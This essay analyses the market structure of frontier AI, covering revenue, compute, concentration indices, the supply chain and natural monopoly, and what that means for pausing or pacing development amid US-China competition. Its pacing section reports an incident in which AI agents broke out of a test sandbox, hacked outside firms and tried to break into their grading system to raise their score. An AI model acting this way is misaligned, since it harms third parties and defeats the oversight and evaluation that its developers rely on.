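# The market structure of frontier AI, and what it means for pausing AI development and for competition between the United States and China

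## The argument that a pause would hand the lead to China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the American companies, and then several of their chief executives, said that development might have to slow down. The Trump administration answered that the United States cannot slow down, because China would not. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the market: how many firms can build such models, how far apart their models are, and what the firms need that a government or a competitor could withhold.

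### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers (the parameters, or weights) and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the network, which predicts each next fragment. The developer compares each prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The developer then trains the model on human ratings of its answers and on problems that a computer can mark, until it is useful as an assistant or as an agent, which uses software tools and works through many steps on its own. Then the developer tests the model and usually releases it.

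Developing and running frontier models takes data, skilled researchers and compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Researchers use compute for the small experiments that show which methods work, then for the main training run, and the company needs more to run the finished model for customers. Better methods can reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Anthropic nonetheless describes compute as the most important ingredient of a frontier model. The company has a stake in that view, since it campaigns to keep American chips out of China, but Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees. It divides the contest into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications built on those models, and a country can be ahead at one of these levels and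 behind at another.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The leading American labs mostly sell closed models, while China has put open-weight models at the centre of its global AI strategy, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress. A slowdown that covers only closed models would therefore leave out much of what Chinese labs produce.

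### Pausing, pacing and the reasons for either

A pause halts the training or development of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing lets capabilities keep improving, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training halts. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects progress to stay rapid but thinks it should be "slower than it otherwise could be". A pause or pacing can be unilateral, with one company or country acting whatever the others do, or joint.

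Amodei gives two reasons for changing speed now. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with less and less human work. Each generation can then arrive sooner than the last, while the people who have to test and understand the results work no faster. He writes that this has been speeding up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Writing code is only part of AI research, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research as a whole now moves.

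His other reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a group of its AI agents broke out of the sealed system in which OpenAI was running them and got onto the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, the computing firm Modal Labs, and possibly other firms. According to Axios, they did it to get a higher score. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to break into the grading system. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about more capable agents behaving the same way. He thinks that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, though he says that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic too. According to the Center for American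 Progress, both companies interrupted training on their new models that July and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Short unilateral halts therefore do happen, though neither company turned its own into a formal pause.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made the first prominent call for a pause in March 2023. In an open letter, it asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. No company stopped, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

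Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people very effectively, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that current models do show what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of the 2023 letter can reply that if the field waits for dangerous models before slowing down, it will have little time left to learn from them.

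The labs' own disclosures revived the subject in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became, according to Axios, the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The OpenAI incident followed in July, and an employee letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after the incident was disclosed.

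The letter's signers asked Washington to support international work on the technical means and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the proposed measures as tools for use if one ever becomes necessary. The signers did not specify how these tools would work. The letter had 1,224 signatures within a day or so, including some from senior executives. The signers said they went to the government rather than their own managers because "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the other side, and Semafor quotes him arguing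 that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

In September, the heads of leading AI companies came round to the idea of slowing down. After an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, Amodei published his essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, had all endorsed its direction (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of them said what rate of progress would be slow enough. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but the limits on speed in Amodei's plan depend on coordination among companies and then among governments. David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of AI regulation, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for Washington.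 If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion, since both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public and both would gain from rules that weaker competitors could not afford to meet, but these incentives do not show whether the danger is real.

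### The objection and its four premises

Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the administration's position on a pause at an event on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes the remark in a report that argues for talks on pacing. At the time, Bessent was due to lead the American side in talks with China on AI. At the same event, hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

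His remark is short for an argument with more steps in it. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Rivals are close behind.
2. Whoever slows down is overtaken.
3. Being overtaken is worse than the risk of going on.
4. No enforceable agreement to slow down together is available.

If all four hold, the United States should not slow down. If any one fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though it might still be true for some other reason. The same argument applies to companies, and this is what the July signers meant by competitive pressure. Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The argument can even apply to a single employee. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI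 to match him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps building it anyway because he thinks other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off.

The lead is the time by which one developer or country reaches a level of capability before another. One way to estimate it is to compare when an American model first does something with when a Chinese model first matches it, though this misses models that companies haven't released. In May 2026 Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially", as IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reported. By late July, however, American labs and policymakers feared that Chinese open-weight models were closing in. An American company's nearest rival may be another American lab, in which case the lead that matters to the company is its lead over that lab, which may be much shorter.

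The objection relies on a rule that Amodei states. Democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects, or the projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. Suppose the lead is L months, and the leader cuts its progress to a fraction s of its old rate while the follower progresses at that old rate. The follower then gains 1 − s months every month and draws level after L/(1 − s) months. For example, a six-month lead would last six months under a complete halt and a year at half speed. Pacing is therefore easier to defend against Bessent's objection than a pause is.

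The calculation assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. Whether that is true depends on how Chinese labs make progress. A lab with enough chips and good methods of its own can keep improving when the leader stops. A lab that gets much of its ability by distillation (training its model on the outputs of a stronger one) may catch up and then have no stronger model to copy. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the real American advantage at about nine times China's AI compute, which is a different kind of lead from being a few months ahead in research.

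The objection also assumes that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than continued development, and on this point it has support from people who want a slowdown. Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he gives two reasons: Chinese projects would run the same risks that American companies were taking care to avoid, and if they came through safely they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks what the leading country would be ahead in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply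 chains however good the model is. The market facts relevant to this premise are how quickly a better model leads to income, weapons or a still better model, and whether the advantage outlasts the next release. The comparison also depends on how likely a catastrophe is if everyone keeps going, and a person who thinks it likely enough will reject the premise even if they take the darkest view of Chinese power.

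Against people who campaign for a pause, the argument depends most on its last premise, because few of them want America to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten points out that PauseAI, one of the most uncompromising groups, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Whether anyone could enforce such a treaty depends on how many parties would have to join and whether each could see what the others were doing. If training needs huge data centres full of chips from a few suppliers, inspectors can count the data centres and the chips. They would have less evidence to check if algorithmic progress let a developer do the same work in a smaller, less conspicuous facility. The terms matter too, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

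Before his essay, Amodei had said that an enforceable agreement for both countries to slow down was "very hard" (Infinity Compliance, *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*). In the essay he ranked a full joint slowdown as the hardest of the international agreements he proposed, and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Beijing's response was hostile, judging by the headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. By December Amodei was backing a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two governments had meanwhile agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and Bessent said in November that they also expected to exchange practices for testing models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed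 on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported his remarks and noted that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

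## How concentrated frontier AI is

A market is concentrated when a few firms account for most of it. In frontier AI, the ranking of those firms depends on the measure used. Revenue shows which companies can pay for the next model, and use shows how much customers rely on each one. Compute limits how much research and training a developer can do. Capability determines which developers a slowdown would have to include, even if they have few customers.

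### Revenue, use, compute and capability

Anthropic now earns the most from selling models. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter (CFi.CN, 2026, *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力*). Part of the gap comes from how the two companies count sales made through cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Anthropic counts all of those sales as its own revenue, while OpenAI, until 2026, counted only 20% of them (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Under OpenAI's old rule, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would therefore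 be roughly $11 billion.

Press reports more often give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by August, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. A company can extrapolate from a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Market shares also go out of date quickly. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, as You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number*.

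OpenAI has by far the best-known consumer product, with around a billion users. Its position among businesses is less clear, because the two main surveys come from investors, and each found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and DeepSeek 1%. By the end of that year, its estimates were 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 8% for Meta, according to Aigazine. a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of spending and that 78% of the companies it surveyed had OpenAI's models in production, against 44% for Anthropic. It surveyed only 100 chief information officers, all at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model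 reality*. Many firms evidently buy from more than one developer, so any single ranking is less meaningful.

The best estimates of each developer's compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts computing power into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

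The leading group is smaller when measured by capability. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also counted three American frontier labs in the summer of 2026, in the interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman 2026). More developers qualify if they only have to reach a fixed level of capability. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model, but by November 2024 sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), though OpenAI had released several better versions by then. The leading models were also close in quality. In head-to-head comparisons by users, the top model had only a 58% chance of beating the one ranked fourth.

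### The supply chain

Frontier developers depend on suppliers whose markets are often more concentrated than their own. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States use these machines to make leading-edge processors, and TSMC makes most AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. Chinese factories cannot buy the machines, so they use older equipment.

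Most chip designers do not own factories. Epoch AI tracks five designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia long had a near-monopoly, which Google has begun to challenge with its own chips, called TPUs. Nvidia's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

Those buyers are mostly the big cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). In the following quarter, Amazon alone took about 27%, or $46 billion of $168 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). These figures include ordinary storage and web hosting. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI chip compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

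Applications are the least concentrated layer. At the end of 2025 Menlo Ventures counted at least ten AI products with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and fifty with more than $100 million. But the largest were the services through which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their models to application makers.

| Layer | Serious suppliers | Largest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | 1 | ASML, 100% |
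| Fabrication of advanced chips | 3 | TSMC, most of the output |
| AI chip design | 5 | Nvidia, more than half |
| Cloud | 3 large, several smaller | Amazon, about 27% |
| Frontier models (business customers) | 3 to 5 | Anthropic, 40% (Aigazine), or OpenAI, 56% (a16z) |
| Applications | Dozens | No dominant firm |

### The concentration index

Economists and competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000/*n*. Because the shares are squared, small firms barely affect the total.

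American agencies use the index to judge mergers. Their threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines and is 1,800 in the 2023 guidelines, which corresponds to between five and six equal firms. If a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, the agencies may presume that it is illegal, and the companies must then rebut that presumption. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, a critique of the draft 2023 guidelines, objected that market shares alone seldom prove harm, but the second Trump administration kept the guidelines, as Global Legal Post notes.

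Menlo's year-end shares for business use of models give a score of 40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834, about the same as a market split equally among three and a half firms. In a16z's survey, OpenAI's 56% share alone contributes 3,136. The two investors disagree about which company leads, but the market is far above the threshold on either set of figures.

The five developers' compute gives an index of about 2,220. This is weaker evidence, because five firms cannot score below 2,000 even with equal shares, and these five probably have less than half of the world's AI compute. Ownership of the chips is less concentrated. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the total, according to a Financial Times story listed in Ben's Bites' *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute*. If no owner has more than 25% and the top five have 71%, the index cannot exceed about 1,700. Further up the supply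 chain, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each have more than 42.4% of their markets, which is enough to put the index for each market above 1,800 whatever the other firms' shares are.

### Whether Chinese and open-weight models count

A concentration index is reliable only if the market is defined correctly. Two products usually belong to the same market if enough customers would switch from one to the other after a small price rise. Goldstein and Salib argue that, by this test, near-frontier models belong to the same market as frontier models. They write that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team consistently offer open-weight models that would have led the field six months earlier, and that many of these are free.

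Counting DeepSeek barely changes the concentration index on Menlo's mid-2025 figures, because its 1% share adds only one point. If five more developers, most of them Chinese, each won 5% of the market and the existing firms' shares shrank in proportion, the index would fall from 2,834 to about 1,720, and the market would no longer be highly concentrated. The worldwide market may already be closer to this, since Menlo surveyed American executives, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. Measures of spending also miss much of the use of open-weight models, because a company that runs a free download on its own machines pays the developer nothing.

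Someone still has to pay for the hardware that runs an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is too large for an ordinary computer. McGuire points out that it needs advanced chips in a data centre, nearly all of them American, and that Moonshot charged more for access than OpenAI and Anthropic charged for some versions of their flagship models. Open weights therefore increase the number of competing models but don't reduce the concentration in chips. The US government could also reduce the number of models competing in the American market. McGuire expected it to ban Chinese models within a year, or at least stop American cloud companies from serving them.

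### Ties between suppliers and developers

Several of the firms in these counts own parts of one another. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg. The shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control. But Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models of their own. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies might put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

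Chip makers have also invested in Anthropic. According to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026), AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia account for $10 billion each. Broadcom has the most complicated ties to Anthropic. It supplies the company with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and now owns about $1 billion of the stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Broadcom could lose money as a supplier, a lender and a shareholder at once.

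Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI data centres. Microsoft had also put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic and Google, yet rents data-centre capacity to both. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into investments like Microsoft's when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, says they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. But these deals also let OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier while owning hardly any computers, so without them there might have been fewer frontier developers.

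### What concentration means for a slowdown

A slowdown is easier to arrange among few parties. An agreement covering the American frontier would need three to five companies. A wider one would have to add Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, because a lab with hardly any American customers can still train a dangerous model. Each company would want to check on all the others. Five companies make ten pairs, while the sixteen labs that had passed GPT-4 by late 2024 would have made 120.

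Governments can also act on the suppliers. McGuire wants the Commerce Department to stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and to ban running those models on American chips anywhere. Companies can get around such controls. The White House says, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Most AI compute is probably outside the leading labs, so limits that applied only to those labs would not stop a newcomer with enough money from trying to rent it.

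Each party also has a lot to lose from a pause. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed roughly $750 billion through 2029, according to CFi.CN. A pause in training would not stop sales of existing models, and in 2025 OpenAI already used about half of its compute to serve customers. But both companies were expecting growth when they made these commitments. OpenAI's growth stalled this autumn, partly because its newest model, as Forlini reports, was poorly received, so the company will find it hard to go without a better one.

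Companies of this size can also put pressure on governments. In July 2026, twenty-five of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, so the leading companies do not always want the same rules. But the suppliers have a fairly clear interest in avoiding a general slowdown. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google sell chips or computing capacity to AI developers and now own shares in at least one of them, so slower growth could reduce both their sales and the value of their shares.

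## Barriers to entry and the question of natural monopoly

If three to five companies agree to slow down, the agreement lasts only while nobody else can reach the frontier without them. High barriers to entry would therefore help a slowdown, though they might also reduce the number of companies further, perhaps to one. In September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek concluded in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. By November 2024 that lead had gone, and in a second paper they called the competition fierce and treated monopoly as a future risk. Their account of the costs hardly changed between the two papers.

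### What a newcomer has to pay for

Training a model costs the same whether it ends up with a thousand users or a billion. Adapting it to a particular job adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it for customers adds a low cost per use. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-4o, which Korinek and Vipra thought was close to the cost of producing them. A developer with more customers has economies of scale, because it can spread its fixed costs over more users. It also has economies of scope, because the same model can check code, edit a letter and plan a holiday.

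The fixed costs have grown quickly. Over the fifteen years to 2024, the compute used for frontier models grew about fourfold a year. Spending on it grew more slowly, about threefold a year, because chips became cheaper. In 2023, Google used about $130 million of compute to train Gemini Ultra, and Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure for all purposes. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold a year.

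Only a small part of this money goes on the final training run of any one model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At this speed, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Anthropic now spends on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so such a run would take less than 0.5% of a year's spending. A newcomer could borrow $140 million. It would find it harder to pay for the research that makes a run of that size produce a frontier model, and then for the chips to serve customers.

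Data is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because developers increasingly train on text generated by other models, so a company with enough compute can make some of the data it lacks. Good public text is still running out, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can also train on material from their own platforms that start-ups cannot use.

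Skilled people are harder to replace. Learning to build frontier models takes years, and researchers prefer employers who can give them a lot of compute, so an entrant usually has to hire from the leaders and pay extra. It can't learn everything from published papers either, because the labs have shared much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

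### Natural monopoly, exactly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything customers want at a lower total cost than any two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units and customers want Q units in total, the condition is

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. This is a statement about costs. A market can meet the condition while several firms compete in it, and a market with a single seller can fail it, for example if the government has banned the others.

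Suppose that developing a model costs $5 billion a year, serving customers costs $1 per unit of use, and customers want 10 billion units a year. One company can supply them for $15 billion. Two companies would spend $20 billion between them, because each has to develop its own model, and five would spend $35 billion. With a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit, one company is always cheapest, so frontier AI easily meets the condition for a natural monopoly if its costs look anything like this. But almost any software meets it too, and the percentage saved by having one company shrinks as the market grows. If customers want 100 billion units, one company spends $105 billion and two spend $110 billion, so the saving falls from 25% to under 5%.

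One way the result can fail is if serving the whole market makes a company inefficient. If its cost rose to $1.60 per unit while two smaller companies could still produce at $1, the single company would spend $21 billion and the two smaller ones $20 billion together. A general shortage of chips or electricity would not have this effect, because the two companies would be bidding for the same supplies.

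The models may also differ, in which case the second developer's $5 billion buys customers something new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found weak evidence of such differences. Some Claude models did better on a programming test than their general ability predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on a test involving images.

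How many companies can survive is a separate question, because it depends on prices. At $2 per unit, customers in the example pay $10 billion more than it costs to serve them, enough to cover the development costs of two companies. If development costs then triple, that $10 billion no longer covers even one company's, unless demand also triples, in which case the market can support two again. Korinek and Vipra wrote that rising investment was pushing the market towards monopoly while rising demand pushed the other way, and they could not say which would grow faster.

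So far demand has kept up with costs, at least for the leader. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, while its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue, however, stalled in the autumn. If it stayed flat while OpenAI's costs kept tripling, the market could lose a frontier developer even if no rival had tried to drive it out.

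### Whether the threat of entry is real

A dominant firm may still have to behave as though it had competitors. In a contestable market, overcharging would attract a new entrant, and that threat is enough to restrain the firm. This works only if firms can enter quickly and recover most of their money if they fail. A training run is a sunk cost, one the firm can't recover, since hardly anyone will pay for a model that has fallen behind. Chips keep more of their value because their owner can rent them out, as SpaceX does when it leases data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

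xAI is the best evidence that outsiders can enter the market. Its Grok-2 model reached the top three on a widely used leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign of how contestable the market is "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". But few people can spend as much as Elon Musk, who also had the data from X, formerly Twitter. Less wealthy entrants did worse. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, paying the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon struck a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. This suggests that a billionaire or a technology giant can enter the market at the frontier, but an ordinary start-up usually can't. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition behind the frontier.

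In 2023 they therefore advised antitrust authorities to keep the frontier open to entrants by watching for predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out, and for takeovers of suppliers and customers. Where competition was too weak to protect users, they suggested regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and access.

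### Tipping and vertical integration

A market tips when a small advantage grows until one firm has nearly the whole market. In several internet platform markets, firms competed for years at heavy losses before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and customers' reluctance to switch providers. Frontier AI clearly has economies of scale, but its network effects are weak because a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour joins. User data helps developers improve their models but is not the main source of quality. It can even help a firm that is behind catch up, if each additional batch of data is worth less than the one before.

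Consumers are more reluctant to switch than businesses, because they get used to one chatbot and may not want a second monthly subscription. Business software can more easily send the same request to another company's model. The shares in a16z's survey imply that at least 22% of large companies were using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Unlike the old platforms, frontier AI can also help build its successors, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. A lab that keeps its best models to itself may pull further ahead with each generation. When Korinek and Vipra described this in 2024, their evidence was that AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code. The effect is now much larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range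 of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. This need not produce a monopoly, because labs with models of similar quality all speed up together. Competition is at risk when one lab has a much better model and delays selling it, which a safety-minded company might do for good reasons.

Vertical integration means that one company does several stages of the work. Google, for example, designs its own chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail. Such a company could refuse chips or data to its competitors, or steer its customers away from their models. Integration could also lower costs, because each stage no longer adds its own profit margin, and protect the developer from a supplier suddenly demanding better terms.

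The worst predictions about AI developers' ties to their suppliers haven't come true so far. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to "strangle" the company, but OpenAI now also rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave. In October 2024, OpenAI made its new investors, including Nvidia, promise not to fund its rivals, but two years later Nvidia was buying billions of dollars of Anthropic stock.

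### Prices and the number of firms at the frontier

A price war between AI developers may lead to monopoly, even though it looks like strong evidence against one. Within twenty months of GPT-4's release, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%. Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of producing one more unit. But a developer that earns only its running costs can't pay for training. If such prices last, companies leave the market until those that remain can charge more.

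By 2026 Anthropic, at least, no longer had this problem. Its third-quarter revenue, even under OpenAI's old accounting rule, exceeded the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute for research, training and serving customers. Customers must therefore have paid much more than it cost to run the models for them, even though they could choose from several other developers. Anthropic still made an operating loss, so it has yet to show that these margins can cover its other costs.

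The labs have also stayed close in capability. Ho and colleagues rated models on a single scale and found the ten best within about 0.2 units of one another in late 2025. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the gap between the first and the tenth was four or five months of progress.

The strict definition of natural monopoly is therefore less informative than it seems. The costs favour large firms, but demand has grown fast enough to support several of them. For the next few years, the market will most likely consist of a handful of very large developers. Anyone planning a slowdown would then still need several companies to agree, and would have to consider who else could enter the market as training gets cheaper.

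### Why the same model gets cheaper every year

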